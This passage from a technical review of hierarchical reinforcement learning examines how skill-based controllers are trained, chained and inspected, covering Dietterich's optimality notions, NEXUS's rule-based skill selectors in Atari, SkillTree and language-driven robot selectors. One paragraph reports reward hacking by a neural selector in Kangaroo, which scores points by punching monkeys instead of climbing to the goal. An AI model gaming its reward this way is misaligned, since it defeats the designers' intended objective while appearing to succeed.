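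The 0.555 success rate also shows that a skill that passes in training may do worse in new layouts. Both skills had to reach a success rate of 0.95 in training. No goal is more than two doorways away, so the shortest plan needs at most five calls: GoTo, CrossDoor, GoTo, CrossDoor, GoTo. If each call succeeded independently at a rate of 0.95, a five-call plan would succeed at a rate of $0.95^5$, or about 0.77. At least one skill must therefore have fallen below 0.95 in the new layouts. GoTo is a likely cause because it was trained in only one room, but the paper does not break down the navigation failures by skill.

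### What a good test result leaves open

A high success rate does not show which goal a network has learned. Suppose one Lift network has learned to raise the cube and another has learned to raise the gripper. Every practice attempt starts with the cube between closed fingers, so the cube and gripper rise together. Both networks therefore earn the same reward and pass the same test, and either could have a success rate of 0.987.

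To tell the two apart, an inspector would have to start Lift with an empty gripper or a slipping cube. Those states are outside Lift's entry set, so the standard test never includes them. The difference may not matter while Lift stays in its usual place in the chain, but it could if someone reuses Lift in a new task or Grasp wrongly reports success.

The reward here is correct, so reading it does not reveal the problem, whereas a careful reader might have noticed the error in the earlier Lift reward that made the arm hover.

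The tests also cover only the sampled starts. Nouri and colleagues tested the skills on new random placements drawn from the same distribution as the training placements. Two of the 15 sets of skills succeeded in all 30 placements, but a set that fails one time in ten would still do so about 4% of the time. More attempts would narrow the range of plausible success rates, and some methods turn such tests into a stated probability of success. But more attempts of the same kind would not show how the skills perform when the cube is well outside the tested area.

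Klissarov and colleagues describe a robot whose trained skill for opening doors fails on a stuck door that has to be pushed and jiggled. The selector cannot help because it can only choose among the skills it has. A policy that controlled every movement directly might have found a way to jiggle the door open.

### The price of training parts separately

Skills that each pass their own tests can still make a poor controller when combined. Suppose a robot has to leave a room and walk to a goal outside. The near door is 3 steps from the robot and 10 from the goal, while the far door is 6 steps from the robot and 2 from the goal. The designer trains one skill to leave the room in as few steps as possible and another to walk to the goal. The first skill takes the robot through the near door, so the whole trip takes at least 13 steps, compared with 8 through the far door.

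The first skill takes the near door because it is 3 steps away and the far door is 6. The second skill then needs 10 steps, so the whole trip takes 13. Going through the far door would have taken 8. Both skills succeed every time, and neither could do its own job in fewer steps, so no standalone test would reveal a fault.

Dietterich called a controller recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. He called it hierarchically optimal if no controller with the same division into subtasks earns more reward on the whole task. The 13-step trip is recursively optimal, and the 8-step trip is hierarchically optimal. Both trips use the same two skills in the same order, so the list of skills does not explain the difference in length.

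The remedy is to tell the first skill what each exit is worth. Dietterich does this by adding a reward for the state in which a subtask ends. With a cost of 1 per step, the near door is worth −10 and the far door −2:

$$\text{near door: } -3 - 10 = -13 \qquad\qquad \text{far door: } -6 - 2 = -8$$

The skill now chooses the far door. Nouri and colleagues mention a version of this idea in robotics, a pick-and-place system that Kim and colleagues built in 2023. Its reward for reaching is higher for positions from which a scripted grasp will work.

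The exit values are hard to know beforehand. In 1995 Dean and Lin proposed guessing them, solving the task, correcting the guesses and repeating. Dietterich notes that this method reaches a hierarchically optimal controller, but that solving the task repeatedly can take as long as solving it undivided. In practice he gave every acceptable exit a value of 0 and every unacceptable one a large penalty, such as −100. This works when the acceptable exits are about equally good, which is not the case in the room with two doors.

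Exit values also tie a skill to one task. If somebody moves the goal so that it is 2 steps from the near door and 10 from the far one, the improved skill still heads for the far door and takes 16 steps, whereas the original skill would take the near door and finish in 5. Dietterich preferred recursive optimality because each subtask can be solved without reference to where it will be used, which makes it easier to share and reuse. An inspector also benefits, because a skill that ignores what comes next can be understood without reading the rest of the controller, although ignoring it added five steps to the trip in the first example.

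A careless exit set can waste steps or, worse, trap the robot in an endless loop even though every skill succeeds. In Dietterich's two-room maze, a natural definition would end the second room's subtask when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most positions, the quickest way to finish is to go back through the door it just used. The first skill then sends the robot to the second room again, and the cycle repeats.

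Even a hierarchically optimal controller can fall short of the best possible one, because the right skill may be missing. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, use a theorem by Fruit and Lazaric that separates the two kinds of loss:

$$\text{total loss after } T \text{ steps} = \text{loss while the selector learns} + T\,(V^* - V^*_\Omega)$$

Here $V^*$ is the value of the best possible policy, and $V^*_\Omega$ is the value of the best policy that uses only the given skills. Training the selector reduces the loss in the first term, but the second term grows for as long as the controller runs.

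Matthews and colleagues reduce that second term by letting the selector choose a mixture. Their agent plays NetHack with five rewards, including one for exploring the map, one for eating and one for better armour, and the selector adjusts how much each counts as the game goes on. This produces a much wider range of behaviour but makes the log harder to read, because each entry is now a list of five weights instead of a name. They also do not require any of the five rewards to produce sensible behaviour by itself.

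### Where the faster learning comes from

Researchers accepted these drawbacks because dividing a task seemed to make it easier to learn. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) investigated the reason using a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk through a maze or push blocks out of the way. Hierarchical methods did well on these tasks, and ordinary flat methods made almost no progress.

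Hierarchy might help for two broad reasons. It might make learning from experience easier, because the selector makes fewer and more meaningful decisions. Or it might produce better experience, because a robot that commits to walking somewhere for ten steps sees more of the maze than one that twitches its joints at random.

To separate the two, they trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one. The shadow took 30% of its training experience from the hierarchical agent and the rest from its own attempts. If hierarchy mainly helped with learning, the shadow should still have failed. It did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks and slightly worse on the plain maze. It did have to learn from the sum of rewards over several steps instead of one step at a time, but any flat agent can do that.

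Nachum and colleagues then tested two methods that had no hierarchical agent. In the first, a flat policy trained on the task took turns with another policy that walked to random places. In the second, five flat policies trained on the same task took turns at random. Without any intelligent choice between policies, each method performed nearly as well as the hierarchical agent on all but one task. Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy came from exploration.

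In their appendix, they merged the separate networks into one network with several outputs. Performance fell for both the hierarchical agent and the flat methods, so keeping the networks separate helped even where the hierarchy did not.

Their hierarchies learned the upper and lower levels together, and they did not test whether skills transfer to new tasks. The arm's skills differ in both respects, but easier exploration probably also helps explain how quickly they learned. Lift needed only 16,000 steps, and it never had to discover grasping because every attempt started with the cube already in the gripper. Popov and colleagues gave a flat policy much the same advantage by starting its practice partway through successful attempts.

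Matthews and colleagues reached the same conclusion as Nachum and colleagues in later work on NetHack. They trained an agent for 40 billion steps. It learned more slowly than the alternatives at first but overtook them after about 5 billion. They then varied how much weight the selector gave to distant rewards. If the advantage came from planning far ahead, reducing that weight should have removed it, but the setting made little difference. They infer that the gain comes from exploration, though partly by ruling out planning as the cause.

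However, hierarchical policies have also outperformed flat ones in experiments without exploration. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded attempts. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, report that a hierarchical method reached the goal in a large maze 90% of the time, compared with 16% for a flat method trained on the same data. They offer two reasons. When the goal is far away, one step hardly changes the estimated distance, so errors in the estimate hide which step is best. Recorded attempts also contain many good examples of reaching somewhere nearby, but few of reaching any particular distant place.

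Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, found something similar with up to a billion recorded steps. On their hardest task, in which an arm moves several cubes in sequence, a flat policy that imitated the recordings failed completely. Splitting it into one network that picks a nearby subgoal and another that moves towards it gave some success. On other tasks, a flat policy improved greatly just by learning from several steps of reward at once, as the shadow agent had.

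Smaller studies also found an advantage for hierarchical agents that exploration can't explain. In *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a flat policy generated the training data and the hierarchical agents still generally did better, though less clearly as the number of levels grew. In *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (2023), a flat agent with access to the same data learned the easier tasks but not the harder ones. But in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Complex 3D Environments* (2023), a hierarchical agent was only slightly ahead of a strong flat one. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also proves that shortening the horizon can make it impossible to identify the best policy from the data.

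Exploration therefore explains much of the benefit when an agent gathers its own experience, but it is not the only benefit. Zhou and Kao then asked whether the finished controller needs the division. They trained a network to reach nearby subgoals, then used it as a teacher for a single flat policy that aims directly at the final goal. Across 20 sets of recorded data, the flat policy scored higher than the hierarchical method on 14 and was within three percentage points on the other six. In the hardest maze for a simulated humanoid, the flat policy succeeded 35% of the time and the hierarchical method 12%. The skill for nearby goals is useful during training but absent from the final controller, so a designer who wants to keep the skills open to inspection may have to give up some performance.

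## How the next skill is chosen

The selector is often the easiest part of a controller to make readable, because it picks from a handful of skills instead of a continuous range of movements. It can be a fixed list, a neural network, a set of written rules, or a language model that issues commands in words. These differ in how much an inspector can learn about why the selector chose a skill.

A reader can predict every choice from a fixed list, like the one Nouri and colleagues gave their arm. The drawback is that the controller responds only to the exit conditions. If somebody pulls the cube out of the gripper during Lift, Lift stays active until the time runs out. The retries in Nouri and colleagues' stacking test already made the list a small set of rules.

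A neural selector can respond to anything in the state, but nobody can see why it chose a particular skill. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Raban Emunds and colleagues use three selectors to choose among the same kind of skills: a neural one, a rule-based one, and a mixture of the two. Their system, NEXUS, plays several Atari games and the survival game Crafter.

### One reward for each skill

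In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that must pick up divers, deal with sharks and enemy submarines, and surface before its oxygen runs out. NEXUS has three skills for this: Rescue, Fight and Surface. Rescue earns a reward when the number of divers on board goes up. Fight earns 1 when the game's score rises and loses 1 when the submarine loses a life. Surface earns 0.1 for refilling the oxygen.

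Each skill also has its own value function, a network that estimates how much of that skill's reward will follow each possible joystick action. The active skill takes the action with the highest estimate. All three skills learn from the same recorded play. At every step the program works out all three rewards, whichever skill was acting, and moves each skill $n$ towards this target:

$$R_{n,t} = r_{n,t} + \gamma\left[\lambda R_{n,t+1} + (1-\lambda)\max_{a'} Q_n(s_{t+1},a')\right]$$

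Here $r_{n,t}$ is the reward of skill $n$ for the current step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The term weighted by $\lambda$ counts what actually happened next, even if another skill was in control. The term weighted by $1-\lambda$ is the skill's estimate of the reward it could get by taking over. In the Atari games, $\lambda$ is 0.65 with fixed rules and 0.5 with a learned selector.

NEXUS gives each skill its own network and reward, but it trains the skills together. If Fight steers the submarine into a diver, Rescue learns from it, so a skill can improve without ever being active. But a skill's estimates also depend partly on which selector chose between the skills during training. All the skills keep changing until training ends, so an engineer can't test and freeze one before starting the next, as Nouri and colleagues could.

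The neural selector also has a value function, which estimates points in the game itself. Because NEXUS chooses again at every step, the estimate for Fight covers one step of Fight followed by the best choices afterwards. One step rarely changes much, so the estimates for different skills may be close. An inspector can print them to see which skill's estimate is highest and by how much, but not what in the scene caused the difference.

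### A shark nearby and little oxygen left

The rule-based selector for Seaquest is short enough to give in full:

1. If oxygen is low or all the divers are on board, use Surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, use Fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, use Rescue.
4. Otherwise, use Fight.

Oxygen is "low" below 10 on the game's gauge, and an enemy is "close" within 40 pixels. Suppose the gauge reads 8 and a shark is 30 pixels away. Rule 1 applies, so the selector activates Surface and the program never checks for the shark. If the gauge read 12, rule 2 would apply and the selector would activate Fight. Anyone can work out the selector's choice for every state on paper.

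Whether the submarine gets past the shark depends on the Surface network, not the rules. Its reward has no term for enemies, but the network may still have learned to dodge them, since a destroyed submarine earns nothing for refilling its tank. The only way to find out is to watch it play. Emunds and colleagues claim to show why a skill is active and what its reward encourages, but acknowledge that neural networks still choose the movements within each skill.

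A person who disagrees with the order of the rules can swap two lines. The researchers made similar changes to a first draft of the skills, rewards and rules that they had asked the language model GPT-4o to write. That draft put nearby threats ahead of oxygen, so in the same situation its rules would have selected a fourth skill, avoiding obstacles. The researchers reordered the rules, lowered the oxygen threshold from 20 to 10, and dropped the fourth skill, moving its penalty for dying into Fight. In Crafter, by contrast, they put combat ahead of eating, drinking and sleeping. The finished rules therefore reflect several human judgements about priority that are easy to find and dispute.

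The mixed selector uses rules to decide which skills are allowed and a learned value function to choose among them. Fight is always allowed, Rescue is allowed when a diver is available, and Surface is allowed when oxygen is low or all the divers are on board. With the oxygen gauge at 8, a shark at 30 pixels and no diver in sight, the rules exclude Rescue, and the value function chooses between Fight and Surface. None of the rules depends on enemies, so the shark can affect the choice only through the value function.

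Emunds and colleagues show a moment when the mixed selector could have rescued a diver but chose to fight. They say this was "likely" because the diver was near the enemy. That is a sensible guess, but with the fixed rules the reason would have been known without guessing.

Their usage figures let us estimate how often the learned part decides. Rescue was active in about 20% of all steps, which was 30% of the steps in which the rules allowed it. The rules must therefore have allowed Rescue in about two-thirds of all steps, and Fight was also allowed in all of those. By the same calculation, Surface was allowed in about 10% of steps. So the network made the final choice in 67% to 77% of steps. Performance fell notably when the researchers replaced its choice with a random one among the allowed skills, so the mixed selector relies heavily on a part that nobody can read.

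### Counting the conditions

Emunds and colleagues compare the size of their rules with the size of those in NUDGE, an earlier system by some of the same researchers. Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, designed NUDGE to choose single actions by logical rules, without first choosing a skill. One of its Seaquest rules is to fire left if the submarine faces left and is to the right of a visible enemy at the same depth.

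NUDGE starts from simple rules, adds one condition at a time, and keeps the candidates whose actions agree best with those of a neural policy that can already play. Reinforcement learning then adjusts a weight for each rule.

| Controller | Rules | Conditions (predicates) | Checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, rule-based selector | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, mixed selector | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

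The last column assumes that a reader goes through NUDGE's rules from top to bottom, that each of the 16 is equally likely to be the one that applies, and that the reader checks every condition of every rule that fails. For NEXUS, it assumes the reader stops checking an "or" as soon as one side is true. If the reader could also drop a NUDGE rule at its first false condition, the average could be as low as 10.4. That is still more than three times the NEXUS figure, but much less than eight times.

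As Delfosse and colleagues describe it, NUDGE also evaluates all its rules together instead of working from top to bottom. Each condition has a probability instead of a yes or no, each rule has a learned weight, and the result is a probability for every action. When oxygen is low and a shark is close by at the same depth, one rule supports going up for air, another going up to evade, and a third going down to evade, while a fourth may support firing. A reader needs the weights as well as the rules to know which action gets the highest probability, which makes NUDGE harder to read in a way that the count does not measure.

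NUDGE's rules specify joystick movements, while a NEXUS rule ends in the name of a neural network, so comparing their rule counts sets a whole controller against the top layer of another. Emunds and colleagues say that their counts cover only the rules, and they use them as a stand-in for simulatability, meaning whether a person can work out from the description what the policy will do. For the choice of skill, NEXUS's four rules are clearly easier to follow than NUDGE's 16. For the submarine's next movement, a person could in principle calculate NUDGE's answer by hand, but not NEXUS's. Nobody has yet tested this on people, since the researchers left a user study for later work.

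### Scores with and without enemies

The table gives average results from Emunds and colleagues for two games, which help show whether readable rules make the controller play worse. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs platforms to reach her baby, and figures above 100% presumably mean that she went on to the next level. The flat policy uses PQN, the learning algorithm on which NEXUS builds. BlendRL, another earlier system, switches between logical rules and a neural policy.

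| Controller | Seaquest: divers | Seaquest without threats: divers | Kangaroo: level completed | Kangaroo without threats: level completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat policy | 4.8 | 4.0 | 47% | 41% |
| NEXUS, neural selector | 9.2 | 6.7 | 71% | 59% |
| NEXUS, rule-based selector | 12.4 | 41.0 | 84% | 52% |
| NEXUS, mixed selector | 10.8 | 15.3 | 86% | 72% |
| NUDGE | 4.1 | 7.3 | 110% | 102% |
| BlendRL | 15.8 | 55.6 | 102% | 118% |

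On the normal games, the rule-based selector did at least as well as the neural one at the goals in the games' manuals. It also scored slightly more points in Seaquest, 2,229 against 2,101. In Kangaroo, the neural selector scored more points, 1,889 against 1,030, but climbed less. Although its scores varied widely between training runs, this result fits what Emunds and colleagues call reward hacking, in which an agent collects points in ways the game's designers didn't intend, such as punching monkeys instead of climbing.

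The two columns without threats come from agents that trained on the normal game and then played a version with the enemies removed, which should be easier. In Seaquest, the rule-based selector rescued more than three times as many divers as before. Rule 2 never applies when there are no enemies, so this selector switches to Rescue as soon as a diver appears. The mixed selector improved much less than the rule-based one, probably because Fight is always allowed and its learned part was trained with enemies present. The neural selector rescued fewer divers than before, and its score fell to zero.

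The rules did not help everywhere. In Kangaroo without threats, the rule-based selector fell from 84% to 52%, the largest drop in the table. The rules hadn't changed, so reading them would not have predicted the drop. The two older systems did better than NEXUS on this test, and BlendRL also did better in Seaquest. Emunds and colleagues attribute these results to detailed hand-written knowledge in both systems, such as exactly when to fire, which takes far more work to produce than a few rules about skills.

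They also tested whether the rewards alone explained the gain by training a flat policy on the same three Seaquest rewards, with the same rules deciding at each step which reward counted. This policy learned some of the behaviours, such as surfacing, but did not coordinate them and scored well below NEXUS. Separate networks seem to have mattered in these games, whereas Zabounidis and colleagues found that one shared network kept part of the advantage.

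All of these selectors need the positions of objects as input. Emunds and colleagues supplied each object's type and position directly, so the system did not have to detect objects in images. They also tested the agents with 10% of the detections dropped and random errors of about three pixels added to the rest. When the errors appeared only after training, every method got much worse at Seaquest, though the two selectors with rules still rescued a fair number of divers. When the agents had also trained with the errors, NEXUS's performance dropped only a little. On a real robot, a rule such as "if an enemy is within 40 pixels" would be only as reliable as the object detector. The value functions also need a fixed list of actions, such as joystick positions, so NEXUS would need a different learning algorithm to control a robot arm.

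### What a log of active skills shows

The simplest record of a hierarchical controller is a plot of the active skill over time. For the mixed selector in Seaquest, about 73% of that plot would be labelled "Fight", because Rescue and Surface together account for only 27%. The label correctly identifies the network in control, but it covers several activities. Sometimes the agent is fighting, and sometimes it is dodging, because the penalty for dying belongs to this skill. At other times, Fight is active because nothing else was worth doing.

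Wolf and Musolesi (2023), in *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the output of a neural selector in small grid worlds. Their agent has four modules: six written rules, a database of earlier attempts, a trained skill for unlocking doors, and a network that learns from the reward of the whole task. The selector gives each module $i$ a weight $w_i$, the weights add up to 1, and the agent blends the modules' action probabilities:

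$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_i w_i(s)\,\pi_i(a \mid s)$$

In one world the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Averaged over ten training runs, the weight starts mostly on the unlocking skill. Once the door is open, at around the eleventh action, the weight shifts to the network trained on the whole task. A person would expect this order, and it is easy to see in the plot.

In another world, the agent has to cross a stream of lava through a narrow gap, and the selector ends up putting almost all the weight on the network trained on the whole task. The plot again shows something useful, that the agent has stopped relying on its readable parts. But it doesn't show how that network, which is in effect a small flat policy, finds the gap. Wolf and Musolesi write that the selector's outputs are enough for insight into the agent's actions "assuming interpretable modules", and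 that assumption fails here.

A module's weight also doesn't measure how much it influences the choice of action. A module with a weight of 0.5 looks important in the plot, but if it gives every action the same probability, it adds the same amount to each and never changes which is most likely. A low weight can also keep a written rule from preventing an action. Suppose the rules have a weight of 0.1 and give stepping into lava a probability of zero, while the learned network has a weight of 0.9 and gives it a probability of 0.05. The blended probability is still 0.045. For this case, Wolf and Musolesi propose letting trusted rules veto actions instead of being averaged with the rest.

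A selector can be fully readable even when its skills have no names. In *SkillTree*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2025) cut 601 recordings of a simulated robot arm in a kitchen into ten-step segments. One network learned to sort the segments into 16 types, each a numbered skill. A second network learned to reproduce the movements of any skill, given its number and the current state. The selector is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that leads to a skill number. It chooses again every ten steps.

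During training the tree is "soft", meaning each question combines all the measurements and gives a probability of going left or right. Wen and colleagues then train an ordinary tree, in which each question compares one measurement with one threshold, to copy the soft one. The robot runs on the copy, so an inspector can read the same tree that makes the choices.

The smallest decision tree uses three tests to choose each skill and completes an average of 3.03 out of four kitchen subtasks, such as opening the microwave and moving the kettle. It has eight end points, so it can use at most eight of the 16 skills. A larger tree with 64 end points averages 3.25. A system with a neural selector averages 3.08, and a tree trained directly to imitate that system's movements averages only 2.11, even with nearly a thousand end points. As with the NEXUS rules, the tree that selects skills can be small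 because other components produce the movements.

The tree tests conditions such as whether one coordinate of one object is above −1.29, then outputs a skill number such as 7 or 12. To find out what the numbers mean, Wen and colleagues held the selector on each skill in turn and recorded which subtasks the arm completed. With most skills, the arm completed some subtasks more often than others, but skills and subtasks did not match one to one. In a log of one successful attempt, the same number often repeats for several choices while the arm works on one subtask. Readers can therefore use the log to divide the attempt into phases, and the test results to tell roughly what the skill in each phase does. People have to name these skills from their behaviour, whereas with NEXUS they wrote the names first and have to check whether the behaviour fits.

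### Behaviour that belongs to no skill

A description of each skill is not always a description of what the controller does, because switching or blending can produce something new. Blending makes this easy to see. Suppose two modules in a grid world have these action probabilities:

| | Left | Forward | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Module B | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
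| Equal blend | 0.275 | 0.45 | 0.275 |

Module A favours passing an obstacle on the left and module B favours passing it on the right, but the blend favours going straight into it. An inspector who had studied the modules separately might well not expect that.

Wolf and Musolesi also tried a selector that hands control to exactly one module at each step. Its log is easier to read because each action comes from one module. In an empty room it did as well as blending, but in the larger of two worlds with a key and a door, its average reward was 0.02, compared with 0.94 for blending. They think this is because it can't combine information from several modules, though the result also depends on how randomly the selector picks.

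Even when only one skill is active at a time, skills can combine in unexpected ways if the choice can change at every step. Under the NEXUS rules for Seaquest, for example, this could happen if the oxygen refilled gradually and the submarine could leave the surface at any time. With oxygen below 10, rule 1 would activate Surface and the submarine would rise. As soon as the gauge reached 10, rule 1 would no longer apply, so Rescue would take over and the submarine would dive. The gauge would soon drop below 10 and the submarine would rise again. It would keep moving up and down just under the surface without rescuing anybody, even though both skills would pass a test on their own and each rule looks reasonable when read by itself.

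This problem would be immediately visible in the log as a rapid alternation between two skill names. An exit set would prevent it by keeping Surface in control until the tank was full, as with the options defined by Sutton and colleagues. NEXUS has no exit sets. Its rules decide both when a skill starts and when it stops, which lets it react immediately when a shark appears.

Many systems compromise by holding each choice for a while. Wen and colleagues hold it for ten steps. When Emunds and colleagues replaced their learned selector with a random one, they held each choice for at least 20 steps to prevent frequent switching. A longer hold gives each skill time to do something recognisable but makes the system slower to respond.

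### Commands in words

In recent robots, the selector is often a language model that outputs the name of the next subtask. SayCan, a 2022 system, used an off-the-shelf language model, and other early systems combined such models with skills trained or written beforehand. These early selectors could make little use of camera images.

In *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), robots clear tables, make sandwiches and fetch groceries. An upper model, which processes images as well as text, chooses the next skill. It receives the camera images and a request such as "can you make me a vegetarian sandwich?" and produces a short command such as "pick up one slice of bread". A lower model receives the images, the robot's joint positions and the command, and produces the movements. The upper model chooses again after one second, or immediately if the user speaks.

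This gives a readable log, with a plain sentence for every second of work. The upper model can also add a remark for the user, which a speech program plays aloud. The software removes that remark before passing the command to the lower model, so an inspector should keep the commands rather than rely on what the robot said.

A single lower-level network, π0, carries out all the commands, even though they look like the names of separate skills. Shi and colleagues trained it on demonstrations cut into labeled pieces of one to three seconds. An engineer can still test one command by typing it in, but retraining "pick up the lettuce" could change "pick up the cheese" because both use the same weights. The system also has no entry sets, so nothing checks that a command makes sense before the arm starts moving.

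That check would have been useful in one of their comparisons, where they replaced the upper model with GPT-4o and prompted it to choose from a list of common commands. It sometimes produced commands to pick up a new object while the gripper was still full, and once produced "pick up bermuda triangle". Written rules can also choose the wrong skill, but only from the skills that exist.

When commands are in words, an inspector needs to know how often the arm does what the command describes. Shi and colleagues report two measurements, each from 20 attempts per task and method, scored by a person who did not know which method was running. "Instruction accuracy" is the share of commands that fit the user's request and the scene. On this measure, their upper model scored over 40% higher than GPT-4o on average. "Task progress" is the share of objects that end up in the right place. Neither directly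 measures whether each movement matched its command.

Their best evidence on that point comes from a test in which an expert, rather than the upper model, typed the commands. The lower model then worked "nearly flawlessly", so they conclude that most failures come from choosing the wrong command. But the expert chose the commands that seemed most likely to succeed, so the test shows that the arm follows good commands and is weaker evidence of how it handles the odd ones that a model might produce.

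*π0* (2024), an earlier paper on the lower model, measured more directly how accurately the network follows language, with ten attempts per task. The network followed commands significantly better than a smaller one that had not started from a model trained on images and text. Commands from a human expert improved its performance on complex tasks, and commands from an upper model helped less. The smaller network gained nothing overall from the expert's commands because it didn't follow them well enough, so a log of those commands would not have accurately described what the robot did.

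*π0.5* (2025) goes a step further and uses one network for both levels. It first writes the subtask as text and then produces the movements:

$$\pi(a, \hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat{\ell})\;\pi(\hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell)$$

Here $o$ stands for the camera images and joint positions, $\ell$ is the user's request, $\hat{\ell}$ is the subtask in words, and $a$ is the movement. The request "put away the dishes" affects the movements only through a subtask such as "pick up the plate", so the words help determine the movements rather than describe them afterwards. The researchers obtained the subtask wording by labelling their recordings by hand and by having experts talk the robot through household jobs one step at a time.

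However, the movements also depend directly on the images, so the network could in principle learn to make the robot pick up whatever is in front of it, with little influence from the words. The network uses all four cameras to choose the subtask but leaves out the rear one when it produces the movements. The main test, in three homes new to the robot, measured how much of each job it finished. Placing half the dishes in the sink, for example, earned about 50%. Like task progress in *Hi Robot*, this score measures the result.

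A more direct test would keep the scene the same and change only the words. With a cup and a plate within reach, the command would be "pick up the cup" in half the attempts and "pick up the plate" in the other half. If the arm follows the words, it will pick up the object named. If it has learned to take the nearest object, it will pick up the same one every time, and the log will be wrong in half the attempts. A test in a kitchen with a single plate on the counter cannot show which of these the arm has learned, because it would make the same movement in both cases.

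## Handing over between skills, and what tests of the parts prove about the whole

Even when the selector chooses the right skill, that skill has to start from wherever the previous one stopped. Nouri and colleagues lost little performance when their arm switched between skills, but they had trained each skill from its predecessor's end states. Without such training, skills that pass every test alone can fail in sequence. Engineers can fix this in several ways, and under certain conditions they can also calculate a minimum success rate for the whole chain from tests of its parts.

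### Skills that fail only in sequence

In *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm to attach four legs to an IKEA table top and to assemble an IKEA chair. Each task had four steps, and the arm had one skill for each step. Lee and colleagues first trained each skill alone, with the furniture parts within 2 cm and 3 degrees of their standard positions.

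Suppose the arm pushes the third leg 10 cm aside while attaching the first. The first skill has succeeded, because its leg is in place. But when the third skill starts, its leg is five times as far out of position as it ever was in training. The network still produces movements, but it was never trained to reach a leg there and may well fail.

Lee and colleagues reduced the problem by returning the arm to the same pose after every step, so that it always starts from a familiar position, although the furniture may still be in an unfamiliar one.

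### Widening the entry set or narrowing the exit set

The most direct fix is to train each skill further from the states in which its predecessor actually ends. Clegg and colleagues proposed this method, known as policy sequencing, in 2018 for simulated figures that put on clothes. Lee and colleagues compared it with their own method, T-STAR, and with single policies trained on the whole task. Each completed step counts as 0.25 of progress.

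| Method | Table: average progress | Table: finished | Chair: average progress | Chair: finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single policy | 0.21 | | 0.22 | |
| Policy sequencing | 0.63 | 59% | 0.77 | 0% |
| T-STAR | 0.90 | 87% | 0.89 | 56% |

The two chair figures for policy sequencing are slightly inconsistent, because an arm that never finishes the fourth step can average at most 0.75. The comparison also has no baseline that runs the skills in sequence without repair, so it doesn't show how much policy sequencing improved on that.

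Policy sequencing becomes harder as the chain gets longer. A skill that must handle more starting states tends to end in more states too. If the arm has to reach across the table for a stray leg, it may knock other parts out of place. The next skill then needs a larger entry set, which makes its own exit set larger, and so on. In chair assembly, the arm learned the first three steps but not the last.

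Another repair adds a short "transition policy" between the two skills, which moves the robot to a state that the next skill can handle. This suits an inspector because the skills themselves stay unchanged and the new policy has a clear job. However, Lee and colleagues point out that it fails if the robot stops too far from a usable state, or if something other than the robot is out of place. Their comparison did not include transition policies, so it does not measure how much they help.

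T-STAR changes where the earlier skill ends as well as where the later one can start. For each skill, an additional network called a discriminator learns to distinguish two groups of states: those from which the skill has started and succeeded, and those in which the previous skill ended. Training pushes its output towards 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. The previous skill $i$ then earns a bonus for a successful ending that looks like a good start for skill $i+1$:

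$$\text{bonus}_i(s) = \mathbb{1}[s \in \beta_i]\;D_{i+1}(s)$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the set of states in which skill $i$ ends successfully, and $D_{i+1}$ is the next skill's discriminator. The first skill now gets more reward if it attaches its leg without scattering the other legs. Training alternates between the skills and the discriminators, so each skill learns to start from a somewhat wider range of states while the skill before it learns to end more tidily.

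To see whether this explained the improvement, Lee and colleagues plotted 300 end states of the third chair skill at four points in training. As training went on, the end states spread out with policy sequencing but drew closer together with T-STAR. But the last hand-over was still weak. If 56% of attempts finished the chair and average progress was 0.89, the failed attempts must have averaged 0.75, so nearly all of them failed at the fourth step.

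### Looking further ahead than the next skill

A state that suits the next skill can still make a later one fail. *Value-Informed Skill Chaining for Policy Learning of Long-Horizon Tasks with Surgical Robot* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two surgical robot arms. One arm picks a block off a peg and hands it to the other, which places it on a second peg. If the block is at the wrong angle after the hand-over, the second arm can hold it but can't fit it onto the peg.

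In their system, ViSkill, each skill receives a target as an extra input, which gives positions for the object and the tool. A network called the chaining policy chooses the targets. It learns to choose them with the help of a value function, which estimates how likely the whole task is to succeed:

$$V(s) = \Pr(\text{the whole task succeeds} \mid \text{the next skill starts from } s)$$

This is much like the value Dietterich attached to each exit of a subtask, except that ViSkill learns it from experience. The skills stay frozen.

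Huang and colleagues tested three simulated tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Flat policy | T-STAR, adapted | ViSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a block between pegs | 14.0 | 67.7 | 85.2 |
| The same, with a turn before placing | 2.6 | 65.3 | 81.8 |
| Open a panel, move an object, close the panel | 0 | 45.4 | 57.1 |

The original T-STAR made no progress on these tasks, perhaps because they reward only success, so Huang and colleagues rebuilt its main idea inside their own system and used that version for the comparison.

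Another ViSkill experiment changed only what the value function measured. When the function measured whether an end state suited the next skill, the success rate on the first task was 66.2%. Measuring suitability for all the later hand-overs raised this to 76.2%, and estimating the success of the whole task raised it to 85.2%. The second task showed the same pattern, so much of the gain seems to come from accounting for more than the next skill.

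They recorded movements in the simulator and replayed them on a real surgical robot, which succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts at the first task. In one failure, the block was at a slightly wrong angle.

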